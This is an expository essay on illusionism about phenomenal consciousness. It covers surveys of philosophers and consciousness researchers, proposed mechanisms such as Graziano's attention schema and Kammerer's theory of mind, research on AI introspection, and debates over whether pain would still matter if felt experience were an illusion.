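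The details of this result don't fit a built-in illusion very well, although it looks like support for one. The children were also less likely to say that the mouse was still hungry, or could still see and hear, than that it still loved its mother. Hunger and seeing are standard examples of states with a felt quality, and the children seem to have grouped them with the body. Their dualism, if that is what it was, separated a person's loves and wishes from the body, whereas the hard problem separates felt qualities from physical processes.

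Dualism may not be the default everywhere either. In 2021 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported what people in six populations, including non-Western societies, thought would continue after death. People were more likely to say that knowledge and desires would continue than that bodily states would, but in every population most answers were not dualist.

A few researchers have tried to connect intuitive dualism with the philosophical puzzle. Neuroscience News' *dualism* page describes a 2024 study that used the stories of Mary and the zombie to argue that innate dualism shapes our intuitions about consciousness. Fischer and Sytsma found that more religious participants were less willing to call the copy conscious, but the correlation was weak.

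### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers are more likely to understand the questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a long survey conducted in late 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. The table gives the relevant figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. They don't add up to 100 per cent because some respondents gave other answers or more than one.

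| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness (1,020 answers) | Functionalism | 33.0% |
| | Dualism | 22.0% |
| | Identity theory | 13.3% |
| | Panpsychism | 7.6% |
| | Eliminativism | 4.5% |
| Is there a hard problem? (998) | Yes | 62.4% |
| | No | 29.8% |
| Zombies (1,610) | Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| | Conceivable but not possible | 36.5% |
| | Possible | 24.4% |

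About 61 per cent think that zombies are conceivable, but most of these deny that zombies are possible, a view held by physicalists such as Balog. Fischer and Sytsma suspect that the word "zombie" influences philosophers too, because philosophers have shown similar biases with other words.

Few philosophers call themselves eliminativists about consciousness, even though nearly a third deny that there is a hard problem. But the survey didn't list "illusionism", the name Frankish prefers, as an option. An illusionist who says that people are conscious in the functional sense might well have picked functionalism.

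Answers to another question show how much the labels matter. Bourget and Chalmers also asked which groups include some conscious members, and only two of 1,092 respondents (0.18 per cent) denied that any adult humans are conscious. Nearly all the eliminativists must therefore have accepted that some adult humans are conscious, skipped the question or given some other answer. Similarly, 7.6 per cent favoured panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is found throughout nature, but only 2 per cent said that some particles are conscious.

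### What consciousness researchers think

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022), surveyed 166 researchers who had attended the main scientific conference on consciousness in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers. About 67 per cent said that explaining all functional and behavioural properties would still leave something about consciousness unexplained. About 67 per cent said that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness is possible, so at least about a third must have said both.

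These answers are consistent if consciousness is a biological state that isn't defined by what it does. But Francken and colleagues concede that the question about functions was ambiguous and that some people may have thought it was about whether consciousness has a purpose.

Almost 90 per cent said that Mary learns something new when she leaves her black-and-white room. This was the only one of these general questions to produce a consensus. Many physicalists can agree, since they think she gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. About 34 per cent said that zombies are possible given the laws of physics. Chalmers's answer would depend on whether those laws include the ones he thinks connect brains with experience. Francken and colleagues didn't ask about illusionism, but about 17 per cent considered Dennett's multiple drafts theory promising, and many others were neutral.

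Bourget and Chalmers don't treat majority opinion as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers they invited completed the survey, and those who did may not be typical. An illusionist can add that if the illusion is as powerful as Frankish says, we should expect most experts to reject illusionism. We should expect the same if illusionism is false, so its unpopularity doesn't help us much in deciding whether it is true.

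## Theories and working models of how the illusion could arise

A good account of how the brain could produce the illusion of felt qualities would make illusionism much more plausible. Frankish concedes that illusionists have so far offered only sketches, but some are detailed enough to compare.

For someone looking at a red spot, a complete account would explain:

- why the redness of the experience seems simple and impossible to describe
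- why it seems directly present, and not like something the person has inferred or detected
- why it seems non-physical
- why it goes on seeming this way to someone who has stopped believing in it

The explanation also can't rely on a felt state at any point. Frankish notes that explaining away the felt qualities of experience would be self-defeating if the introspective states that represent it had real felt qualities themselves. Introspection might lead straight to judgments such as "this has a reddish feel", or it might first produce something more like an inner perception. Either way, illusionists have to describe the result in terms of what it does.

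An account could pass this test and still be false. A realist could accept the mechanism and say that it explains our talk about experience but not experience itself. But if no account could pass, illusionists would have replaced experience with an illusion that is just as unexplained.

### What introspection leaves out

In 1968 David Armstrong tried to explain why the mind seems non-physical by comparing it to a stage trick. A woman sits in front of a black backdrop with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't see her head, and it looks to them as if she doesn't have one. Armstrong thought that people make a similar slip from the first of these claims to the second:

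1. I am not aware that my pain is a brain process.
2. I am aware that my pain is not a brain process.

The first claim is true of almost everyone, since introspection doesn't reveal neurons. But failing to notice something doesn't usually create the impression that it is absent. You can't see a lake's molecules from a hilltop, but the lake doesn't look as if it has none. The trick with the cloth works because people expect to see a head on top of a body. Armstrong's explanation needs a similar expectation, perhaps that anything physical will appear to have a size and a shape. He would also have to explain why pain seems more mysterious than the belief that Paris is the capital of France, because introspection doesn't reveal the neurons involved in that belief either.

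Frankish also thinks the illusion depends on missing detail. A sensory state has many chemical and biological properties, carries information about the world, and affects what a person thinks and wants. Introspection represents all this as one simple feel. He borrows Georges Rey's example of a child in a dark cinema who takes the cartoon creatures on the screen to be real. The child's illusion depends on their visual system not registering the separate frames.

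This explains well why redness seems simple and hard to describe, since people can't describe parts they have no access to. It is less good at explaining why redness seems so vivid. If introspection only left things out, we might expect our experiences to seem vague. Illusionists must therefore also claim that introspection adds something false.

### The comparison with colour

Derk Pereboom uses colour as a model of how introspection could mislead us. Many philosophers since Galileo have thought that vision represents a tomato as having a redness that resembles the sensation it causes, although nothing on the tomato's surface does. If they are right, vision misleads everyone about every coloured thing they see. Pereboom suggests that introspection may similarly represent experiences as having qualitative natures that they lack, though he claims only that this is an open possibility. If it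 seems less believable than the claim about tomatoes, he thinks this is because we can check vision with instruments or by moving around, but can't check introspection in these ways.

The comparison with colour shows that an error could be universal and could persist after people stop believing it, since people who accept the theory about colour still see tomatoes as red. But it doesn't explain how the illusion of phenomenal experience arises. We can explain the tomato's false redness by saying that the mind attributes a quality of its own sensation to the fruit. An illusionist can't explain the sensation's false redness in the same way, because some further state would then have to be reddish.

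Other illusionists think the illusion is about objects outside the mind. In their view, vision represents objects as having phenomenal colours in addition to their physical ones. This fits Sytsma's suggestion that people without philosophical training think of colours as belonging to objects. Frankish regards this view as a variant of ordinary illusionism, and its proponents still have to explain how a brain could represent a quality that nothing has.

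Rey thinks people project the quality. We have a functional concept of pain, which we link to information about a pain's location and intensity, and to how other people behave when hurt. When we reflect on our own pains and other people's, we develop a second concept, of pain as the single thing that we are aware of in ourselves and that causes the behaviour in others. Rey suggests we come to believe in stable selves in a similar way, because our concerns and our reactions to people are stable.

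Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, prefers theories that build the illusion into introspection itself, because they more easily explain why it doesn't weaken when people reflect on it and recognise it as a mistake.

### Humphrey's feedback loops

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has proposed a built-in mechanism with an evolutionary history. Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, describes how it is supposed to work:

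1. Early animals responded to stimulation of their bodies in ways that expressed whether it was good or bad for them. Humphrey calls this responding "sentition".
2. Over the course of evolution, these responses became internal and private.
3. They began to interact with incoming sensory signals, which created feedback loops between sensory and motor regions of the brain.
4. Activity going round these loops lasts long enough to create what Humphrey calls a "thick moment" of experience. It can settle into a complex pattern that repeats itself.
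5. When the animal monitors this pattern introspectively, it gets the impression that its experience has a phenomenal dimension.

Humphrey named the repeating pattern the "ipsundrum", by analogy with the object Richard Gregory built to look like an impossible triangle. Someone examining the brain from outside would see only neural activity, just as someone walking around Gregory's object sees only an awkward structure.

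Gregory's object looks like a triangle from one position because two parts at different distances line up and seem to touch. Humphrey has no equally clear explanation of why a loop of neural activity would seem reddish or non-physical to the creature that monitors it. Many processes in the body repeat, and people can monitor some of them, such as breathing, without finding them otherworldly.

Humphrey thinks the illusion serves to make creatures enjoy being alive, give them a sense of self they want to preserve, and lead them to project felt qualities onto the world, which then seems more worth exploring. Part of his evidence is the case of H.D., a woman who had been blind since childhood and had eye surgery in her twenties. Afterwards she could recognise objects and was learning to find her way around by sight, but she insisted she was still blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey thinks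 surgery had restored her visual perception but not her visual sensation, which was what mattered to her.

A realist could accept this description of H.D. and say that she lacked real phenomenal experience. Her depression could also have had other causes, such as disappointment at how poorly she could see. Marcinčinová considers the function of the illusion a key part of the illusion problem, though she notes Frankish's suggestion that it may have no function and be a by-product of introspection. If the illusion helped our ancestors survive, that would explain why evolution preserved it, but not why monitoring a feedback loop would produce it.

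Humphrey no longer calls himself an illusionist and now describes his view as "phenomenal surrealism", because he thinks that sensations represent how a creature feels about what is happening to it, and that the brain makes no mistake in representing them with non-physical properties. In his 2023 book he also rejects the analogy with Gregory's object. Kammerer still counts him as an illusionist, since on Humphrey's theory phenomenal properties appear to exist but don't.

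### A simplified model of attention

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) starts from what people say. He imagines that Bob looks at an apple and says it is red. Light from the apple causes activity in Bob's visual system, which builds a simplified model of the apple. Other parts of his brain use this model to form the thought that the apple is red and to control his speech. The model is automatic, so Bob can't decide to see a banana instead. It is also inaccurate, because it reduces a complicated spectrum of reflected light to a single colour.

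Bob then says that he also has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that this statement needs the same kind of explanation. Bob's brain must contain information that he is having an experience, or he couldn't think or say that he was. If this information came from a non-physical feeling, some neurons would have to detect the feeling, as cells in the retina detect light. Graziano calls these detectors "consciousness Geiger counters" and thinks there is no reason to believe in them. A physicalist who identifies the feeling with a brain state doesn't need them either, so this is mainly an argument against dualists.

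According to Graziano's attention schema theory, which he first proposed with Sabine Kastner in 2011, people who describe their experience are describing what the brain's model of its own attention represents. The brain has limited capacity, so it processes some signals deeply at the expense of others. To control this process, the brain needs a rough model of it, much as it uses a model of the body to control an arm. The model doesn't need to include neurons or the competition between signals. When a person looks at an apple, the model represents attention as something inside the person that can take hold of the apple without touching it.

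Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", because "illusion" suggests that nothing is there. He compares consciousness to a photograph of a house that someone has photocopied until it is almost unrecognisable. The copy makes the house look small, smudged and two-dimensional, but it still depicts a real house. The theory can still be strongly illusionist in Frankish's terms, because the brain is misrepresenting attention, which has no felt quality.

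Attention schema theory has led to more experiments than the other theories discussed here. If people use a model of their attention to control it, attention without awareness should be possible but hard to control. Graziano's group tested this by briefly showing people a visual cue and hiding it from awareness with a second image. In a 2016 study led by Taylor Webb, hidden cues still attracted people's attention, but their attention was less stable over time than when they were aware of the cue. In a 2020 study led by Andrew Wilterson, the cue predicted where a target would appear, and people learned to use it to direct their attention only when they were aware of it.

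In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano also described an artificial agent they had built to track a moving ball through visual noise. The agent did this by moving a small window of attention, where it could see more clearly. It learned the task when it had a representation of where the window was, and did much worse without one.

These results support the claim that a model of attention is useful and that awareness and control of attention go together. They don't show that the model is the source of our belief in felt qualities. Other theories, including global workspace theory, also predict that people will control their attention better when they are aware of a cue. The artificial agent used its model successfully, but its performance doesn't suggest that it represented attention as mysterious.

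A 2019 study by Arvid Guterstam and colleagues is more relevant to the content of the model. People judged how far an upright paper tube could tilt before falling, while a picture of a face looked at it from one side. On average, their answers suggested that they treated the gaze as a gentle force pushing on the tube. The effect disappeared when the face was blindfolded. Very few participants said they believed that anything comes out of the eyes, so this looks like an automatic and false model of attention that persists whatever people believe. However, the study concerns other people's attention, and a force that can push over a tube is not a good example of something that seems non-physical.

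Graziano thinks other theories of consciousness could use the same approach. Global workspace theorists, for example, could keep their account of which information is conscious and add that the brain builds a simplified model of the workspace, and that this model leads people to say they have an inner experience. This would give them a reply to Chalmers's complaint that their theory doesn't explain why consciousness seems mysterious. So even if Graziano's general approach is right, that wouldn't show that attention is what people misrepresent.

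### Certainty about the middle of a prediction

Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson proposed another mechanism in a 2019 article, *Bayesing Qualia*. They start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its picture of the world when the predictions fail. On this theory, the brain makes estimates at several levels. At a high level it may estimate that there is an apple on the table, and at a middle level that something red and round is in a certain part of the visual field.

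Clark and his colleagues think it makes sense for the brain to assign especially high confidence to some of these middle estimates. You might wonder whether the apple is wax, or a green apple under a red lamp, and still be sure that you are looking at something reddish. A creature that can represent its own estimates may notice that it stays certain of the reddishness even while it doubts things about the world. It will then tend to treat the reddishness as separate from the apple and as something it knows in a special way, and it will become more puzzled as it thinks about this further.

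This account explains well why experience seems direct and certain, without appealing to felt states. It has more trouble explaining why experience seems non-physical. People can be as certain that something looks round as that it looks red, but philosophers seldom describe apparent roundness as a deep mystery, as they do apparent redness. Clark and his colleagues could add that we understand roundness better because we also learn about it through touch and geometry. Their account doesn't have to be illusionist, either. They hold that the brain infers the existence of qualia to predict its input, as it does with dogs and cats, and a useful inference may be true.

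Dennett suggested that people mistake successful predictions of their own reactions for properties of things. A baby seems cute because we are disposed to smile at it and protect it, but we attribute the cuteness to the baby. Frankish's related proposal, the response schema, is that introspection monitors the pattern of reactions that an experience evokes. This would explain why pain, which provokes strong reactions, seems to have such an obvious quality. It explains less well why two similar shades of grey look different, since hardly anyone reacts to them differently.

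### Representing a property that nothing has

All these mechanisms require the brain to represent felt qualities that don't exist. According to some theories of meaning, a concept is about whatever typically causes people to use it, as water causes people to use the concept of water. If phenomenal properties don't exist, they can't cause anyone to use the concept of them. Frankish agrees that illusionism fits badly with these theories. Illusionists could say that the concept would respond to phenomenal properties if there were any, or that people construct it from simpler concepts that do refer to something, but he finds neither suggestion attractive.

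He thinks illusionists would do better to say that a concept gets its content from its functional role, its connections to other concepts, to sensory states, and to what people then think and do. Nobody has ever met a ghost, but we can tell that a child has the concept from what the child expects a ghost to do. On this view, you have the concept of phenomenal redness if you apply it when you look at ripe tomatoes, judge it more similar to phenomenal orange than to phenomenal green, and think that you couldn't explain it to someone born blind.

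Levine doubts that anything like this can capture how rich and specific our thoughts about experience are. In his view, when you think about what it is like to see green, the greenish quality is itself part of the thought, so no description of a role could replace it. Frankish answers with an argument from Rey. Even if the quality were part of the thought, some mechanism would have to detect it and pass on information about it before you could remember it or compare it with other qualities. That mechanism would have to represent the quality in some ordinary way, and illusionists can appeal to this representation and leave out the quality.

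Rey's argument explains well how we use information about experience, but Levine's worry is also about what experience is like. Levine could accept that a mechanism passes on the information and still insist that a list of similarities and reactions doesn't convey how green looks.

Frankish himself suggests a hybrid concept, which combines the ability to recognise a certain sensory state with a mistaken theory of what that state is. The theory is roughly that the state has a simple, intrinsic and immediately known property. People might be born with this theory, work it out for themselves or learn it from their culture.

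This explains how phenomenal concepts could be so specific even if there are no phenomenal properties. A person who can distinguish thousands of shades can form thousands of hybrid concepts, all containing the same theory. Frankish adds that the theory may affect how things seem, so that we introspect our sensory states as phenomenal, as we might see a flat hologram as a solid object. But the illusion then depends heavily on the theory, and Frankish doesn't say in detail where the theory comes from.

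### Why the illusion is so hard to imagine

Kammerer thinks earlier theories also miss the strangest feature of the supposed illusion, which is that hardly anyone can accept that felt experience is illusory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but people who measure the lines easily accept that they are equal, even though they still look different.

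In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer argues that illusionism is hard to imagine as well as hard to believe. You are extremely confident that you have two hands, but you can easily imagine that you are hallucinating them. It is much harder to imagine that you seem to be having an experience of red but are not having one. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this difference the illusion meta-problem. Pereboom's point that we can't check introspection with instruments might explain why illusionism is hard to believe, but not why it is hard to imagine.

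The 2019 theory traces the difficulty to the innate and partly automatic system that we use to understand minds, both our own and other people's. Kammerer combines it with a version of the hybrid account. The concept of an experience of red has two parts, a sensory concept of red, which is about the surfaces of objects, and a general concept of experience. Four principles give the core of the general concept:

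- **Appearance.** Things can appear to people, correctly or incorrectly.
- **Receptive affection.** Things appear to people because of internal states that they undergo passively. These states are experiences.
- **Resemblance.** What appears to a person is whatever their internal state resembles as closely as any state they could be in.
- **Individuation.** An experience of something is an internal state that makes that thing appear.

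Kammerer claims that our innate theory of mind treats experiences as if they resembled what they are about, though he doesn't think they do. The theory's principles make it easy to think about ordinary illusions. They imply that if a red rose appears to Julie, she must be in the state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in that state whether or not a rose is there, so we can easily imagine her hallucinating one.

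The result is different when the thing that appears to Julie is her own experience:

1. Suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose.
2. By the principle of resemblance, she is in the state that most resembles an experience of a red rose.
3. An experience of a red rose is itself one of the states she could be in, and nothing resembles a thing more than the thing itself.
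4. So Julie is having an experience of a red rose.

According to this theory of mind, an experience can't appear to someone who isn't having it. Conversely, anyone who has an experience is in the state that most resembles it, so it appears to them that they have it. People whose brains use this theory will therefore find it obvious that they can't be wrong about how things feel, and that they can't have a feeling without being aware of it. They will also find illusionism contradictory, even if it is true.

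Kammerer avoids the contradiction by using a different concept of appearance. In a scientific sense, something appears to you if you have a momentary disposition to believe in it that your other beliefs can't remove. It isn't contradictory to say that experiences appear to exist in this sense but don't exist. Illusionism remains counterintuitive, but it is no more incoherent than the claim that colours, as we ordinarily think of them, are not on the surfaces of things.

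Kammerer notes that other relations could replace resemblance in the argument, provided that every experience stands in the relation to experiences of its own type and to no other experiences. He also accepts that a purely physical creature might satisfy the other three principles. He is an illusionist because he thinks that nothing satisfies all four.

He offers no direct evidence that people have this theory of mind and says he is only trying to show how the difficulty could arise. To support the idea, he points out that Aristotle and Epicurus both explained perception by some kind of resemblance. He adds that our intuitive physics is also badly wrong, since people think that vacuum cleaners suck and that a thrown object carries a force inside it. But the views of famous philosophers are weak evidence about an innate system in everyone. If the system is innate, we would expect people in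 every culture to find it hard to imagine merely seeming to be in pain. Researchers could test that, though surveys so far have mostly asked other questions.

A realist can say more simply that we can't imagine experience being an illusion because it isn't one. Kammerer's theory doesn't rule this out, but it weakens the objection that illusionism must be false because it seems absurd, since the theory predicts that illusionism would seem absurd whether or not it is true.

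In his book *House of Mirrors*, Kammerer (2026) defends illusionism and calls his explanation of the illusion's unusual strength Meta-Cartesianism. The name fits his earlier idea that people have a mistaken Cartesian theory of their own minds, on which introspection can't go wrong.

The table gives a rough rating of how much each account would explain if its mechanism were real.

| Account | Simple and ineffable | Directly present | Non-physical | Survives disbelief | Hard to imagine as an illusion |
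|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Pereboom | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Humphrey | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Graziano | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Clark, Friston and Wilkinson | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Kammerer | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Several of these accounts are compatible. A simplified model of attention might explain why experience seems simple and present, while an innate theory of mind might explain why we can't take seriously the idea that the model is wrong. None of the accounts is rated "Yes" for explaining why experience seems non-physical. Most explain why introspection wouldn't reveal that experience is physical, but as with Armstrong's headless woman, that isn't quite the same as explaining why it seems non-physical.

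### A program that concludes its experience is not physical

Building a mechanism is one way to test whether it could produce these judgments. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris published a small software agent that illustrates parts of an illusionist theory. The agent receives information about colours and has built-in assumptions about colours and experiences, written as logical statements. From these it derives the conclusion that its own experience of colour is not physical.

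It isn't hard to see how a program could reach such a conclusion. Suppose its camera measures the light from a tomato, but the part of the program that answers questions receives only the label "colour 7". It can tell colour 7 from colour 8, but if someone asks how they differ, it can only answer that they are different. Suppose it also assumes that words can fully describe any physical property. It could then reason as follows:

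1. Words can fully describe every physical property.
2. Words cannot fully describe what colour 7 is like.
3. So what colour 7 is like is not a physical property.

The program's reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is false, because colour 7 is just a label that its camera produces. Few people would say that such a program has felt experiences, so the example meets the requirement that the explanation use no felt state. It also shows how limited access to a state could make the state seem simple and ineffable.

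The weakness of this kind of model is that programmers choose the assumptions. The premises already imply that colour experience is non-physical, and the program doesn't explain why a human brain would accept them. It also doesn't reproduce the persistence of the illusion. If a programmer deletes the first premise, the program stops drawing the conclusion, whereas pain still seems to have a felt quality to philosophers who reject every argument for dualism. An illusionist could reply that in people the premise belongs to an innate system they can't edit, as Kammerer proposes, but that claim needs evidence from studies of the brain.

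Large language models also produce fluent reports of experience, though nobody gave them explicit premises about it. These reports are weak evidence either that the models are conscious or that they are under an illusion like ours, because the models learned from human writing that includes descriptions of pain and philosophers' arguments about zombies. Developers then trained many of them further in how to talk about themselves. We would expect such models to write about the redness of red even if nothing inside them resembled human introspection. It would be much more informative if a system that had never encountered such writing began to puzzle over its own states.

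Some researchers have therefore tested whether models' reports depend on their internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been added. But Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, who asked 21 models about their own knowledge of language that year, found no evidence that the models had special access to it. Lindsey's result suggests that a model can sometimes report on its own states, but illusionists need a system that also misrepresents those states as having felt qualities, and a model that does the first may not do the second. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*,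 propose studying the forms that introspection could take in natural or artificial minds, and some of these might be accurate enough that no hard problem would occur to the system.

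## Whether pain still matters if phenomenal experience is an illusion

Even a complete explanation of how the brain creates the illusion of felt qualities would not satisfy people who reject illusionism on moral grounds. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pain is bad only because of how it feels.
2. If illusionism is true, no pain feels like anything in the relevant sense.
3. So if illusionism is true, pain isn't bad.
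4. Pain is bad.
5. So illusionism is false.

Illusionists accept that people feel pain in the functional sense, as Frankish says in reply to Strawson. A realist may still think that this account leaves out what makes pain bad.

### Can a moral conviction be evidence about the mind?

Line 4 is about as certain as anything in ethics, so it seems reasonable to reject a theory that contradicts it. But line 1, a theory of why pain is bad, is much less certain. Someone can be sure that torture is wrong without having any view about phenomenal properties. Frankish similarly argues that our ethical practices depend on agreement that pain is bad, which is compatible with many accounts of what makes it bad.

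Kammerer argues in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* that illusionism's disturbing moral consequences give people a motive to reject it, but justify rejecting it only if people have good grounds for the moral beliefs it threatens. If those grounds come from introspection, illusionism casts doubt on them. If they are independent of introspection, the moral argument might work, but Kammerer thinks it would then count against the most plausible forms of physicalism as well.

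Balog thinks illusionism is morally harmful but doesn't treat the harm as proof that it is false. She says that if illusionism were true, we would have to accept it, even if that meant giving up our moral concerns.

### Kammerer's normative challenge

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks illusionists should explain what their view implies about value. He imagines a man named Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no effect on his later behaviour. It seems obvious that this hour is bad, and that it is bad because of how Piotr feels, since it leaves him with no trauma or unhappy memories.

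The example supports a principle that Kammerer calls Phenomenal Value, which says that some ordinary phenomenal properties, such as the feel of pain, are or would be enough to make a situation good or bad in itself. An illusionist can accept this, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. Exclusive Phenomenal Value adds that no other property that actually exists is enough to do so. Illusionists have three options:

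- **Nihilist.** Accept both principles. Since nothing has phenomenal properties, nothing is good or bad in itself.
- **Moderate.** Accept only Phenomenal Value. Pain is bad for some other reason, but probably less bad than it would be if realists were right.
- **Conservative.** Reject both principles. Pain may be as bad as people think, but the illusionist must explain away the intuition about Piotr and say what does make pain bad.

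The case of Piotr's zombie twin, Zombie Piotr, shows why moderates should think pain is less bad. Every night, in the functional sense of the words, he judges that his state is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Kammerer thinks this is bad too. But it would be exactly as bad as Piotr's hour only if Zombie Piotr's reactions were as bad as the feel of Piotr's pain. A similar match would have to hold for every other pain and pleasure, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence".

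If pain is less bad than people think, torture and factory farming may be less bad too. How much this would affect our decisions depends on what else has value. If only the experiences that people take to be phenomenal mattered, an illusionist could reduce the importance of all of them by the same proportion, and every comparison between them would stay the same. If natural beauty also matters in itself, pain would matter less relative to it.

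Conservatives can say that Piotr's pain is bad because he dislikes it and wants it to stop. A masochist who enjoys a pain doesn't seem badly off, and people with pain asymbolia aren't bothered by theirs. Kammerer replies with the case of Andrei, who spends an hour each night in the same physical and functional state as Piotr but feels only bliss. Andrei has the same dislike and frustrated desire in the functional sense, yet his hour doesn't seem nearly as bad. Kammerer suspects that when dislike seems to explain why pain is bad, we are thinking of dislike as something felt. Andrei resembles Goff's pain-pleasure inverts, so someone who finds inverts incoherent won't be persuaded.

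Kammerer leans towards the moderate option. He thinks it would be strange if such a radical change in our view of the mind left our view of value untouched.

### Badness without a felt quality

Frankish rejects Phenomenal Value and thinks Kammerer gives too much weight to realist intuitions. When Frankish imagines Piotr's hour, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had, imagines it being worse, and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a functional state. He is therefore imagining Zombie Piotr's state with a "theoretical gloss", and the gloss shouldn't make the state any worse.

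Frankish thinks Zombie Piotr seems better off than Piotr only because we imagine the two differently. We imagine Piotr's pain by remembering a pain, but we imagine Zombie Piotr's state from a brief description of a few desires and judgments. Frankish thinks that if we could imagine all the detail, we would find the two states equally bad, because they would be the same state.

Kammerer had considered a similar reply, that the illusion is strong enough to make us think pain is bad because of its supposed feel. He thought this was probably the best reply for a conservative, but he doubted that this intuition disappears when people are most convinced of illusionism.

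Frankish also argues that Kammerer's example doesn't isolate the feel of pain. Piotr can't move and later forgets everything, but during the hour he presumably still has most of the usual reactions to pain. To imagine the feel alone, we have to suppose he isn't tense or anxious, can think calmly about pleasant things, doesn't want relief, and doesn't believe he is in pain. Frankish can't imagine that such a state would be excruciating. He thinks it would be worse to have all the reactions without the feel. A realist could say that the feel and the reactions can't occur separately, but would then find it harder to argue that the feel alone makes pain bad.

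Frankish holds that pain is bad because of how it affects us. Someone in severe pain has a powerful sense that part of their body is being harmed. The pain seizes their attention, disrupts their thoughts and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. They feel helpless and afraid, in the functional sense. Although this state is functional, Frankish considers it bad in itself, because it would be bad even if it led to no other bad state.

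A realist may ask why these reactions matter if nothing is felt. Frankish could ask in return why felt awfulness matters. The realist will probably say that anyone in pain is directly acquainted with its badness, but Frankish thinks this is little more than admitting that we can't give a substantive answer.

Kammerer thinks the hardest part of the challenge is justifying the belief that pain is bad. Illusionists say that introspection systematically misrepresents pain, so they can't easily rely on it to show that pain is bad. Frankish answers that states like pain reliably cause people to believe that they are in a bad state. But this justifies the belief only if those states really are bad. Kammerer suggests that we might learn that they are bad through empathy with other people, though he admits that we can also be made to feel empathy for inanimate objects.

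### A patient in severe pain

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a kidney stone. She is doubled over, can't follow the nurse's questions, and begs for the pain to stop. The nurse has a painkiller that would work. The table compares what a typical realist and an illusionist like Frankish would say about this case.

| Question | Realist | Illusionist |
|---|---|---|
| Is she afraid, distracted and desperate for relief? | Yes | Yes |
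| Is there also a felt awfulness? | Yes | No, though there seems to be |
| What makes her state bad? | Mainly the felt awfulness | The reactions |
| How does she know that it is bad? | She is directly acquainted with its badness | Her belief is a reliable effect of such states |
| Should the nurse give her the drug? | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a nurse has a drug that would relieve a woman's pain. If illusionism is true, we can no longer use the realist's explanation of why the woman's state is bad, and she can no longer have a special kind of certainty about it. But illusionism doesn't change what the nurse can see, what the woman can tell her, or the effects that the drug would relieve. Frankish would say that the nurse's reasons to help are just as strong. On Kammerer's moderate view, they may be somewhat weaker, but the nurse should still give the woman the drug. Only a nihilist would say that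 the woman's pain gives the nurse no reason to help.

Illusionism could make more difference in less familiar cases. Kammerer points out that we worry very little about any unconscious pain that might occur in a patient's brain during surgery under anaesthetic. A realist can explain this by saying that nobody feels such pain. An illusionist who thinks pain is bad because it frustrates a desire must explain why unconscious frustration would matter so much less. Frankish could answer that an anaesthetised patient has few of the reactions that make pain bad. The difference from a conscious patient would then be one of degree, and neuroscientists might discover that some anaesthetised patients have more of these reactions than doctors assume.

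### Balog's warning

Balog fears that people who came to believe illusionism would see human beings as most of us see robots, as unfeeling machines without moral status.

Balog imagines Zombie-Mary, who knows everything about human biology but has never felt anything. At the scene of a road accident, Zombie-Mary feels no horror or sadness. Balog thinks Zombie-Mary couldn't understand why pain is bad, because our moral concepts depend on our experience of suffering and flourishing. If illusionists are right, we are all in Zombie-Mary's position.

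The example is less damaging than it looks. Balog describes Zombie-Mary as a physical duplicate of an ordinary scientist, so Zombie-Mary would turn pale, call an ambulance and perhaps lie awake that night. She would be horrified in the functional sense. A reader who pictures her as cold and indifferent is picturing someone with a different brain.

Balog also cites a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that the more capacity for experience people attribute to a creature, the more they want to avoid harming it. Other studies have linked belief in a soul with helping behaviour and a sense of meaning. These findings are only indirect evidence about illusionism. Gray and her colleagues counted hunger, fear and pain as forms of experience, all of which illusionists attribute to people in the functional sense.

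Balog may still be right about a popular version of the view. Someone who hears that consciousness is an illusion might take this to mean, as Strawson does, that nobody suffers, and might then care less about others. Frankish would say this person has misunderstood illusionism. He doesn't want people to stop talking about what their experiences are like, any more than he wants them to give up computer icons and type commands.

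### Ethics without sentience

Sentience is the capacity for phenomenal states, and many people think it separates the creatures that matter morally from those that don't. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that physicalists should give up this idea even if they think phenomenal consciousness is real. He compares sentience to the will of God, which believers agreed they must obey while disagreeing about what it was.

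His first argument is that sentience may be indeterminate. Suppose phenomenal consciousness in humans is a way of broadcasting information around the brain. An octopus will probably have a process that resembles ours in some respects and differs in others. Kammerer thinks physicalists must admit that introspection misdescribes the human process, so we can't use introspection to judge whether the octopus's process is similar enough to count as conscious. There is also no further fact to discover, so in some cases we would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". Kammerer thinks moral status shouldn't depend on such a decision.

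His second argument is that people were confident that feelings matter because introspection seemed to reveal the value of feelings directly. If introspection misdescribes feelings, this confidence is no longer warranted, even if scientists find a sharp boundary between creatures that have feelings and creatures that don't.

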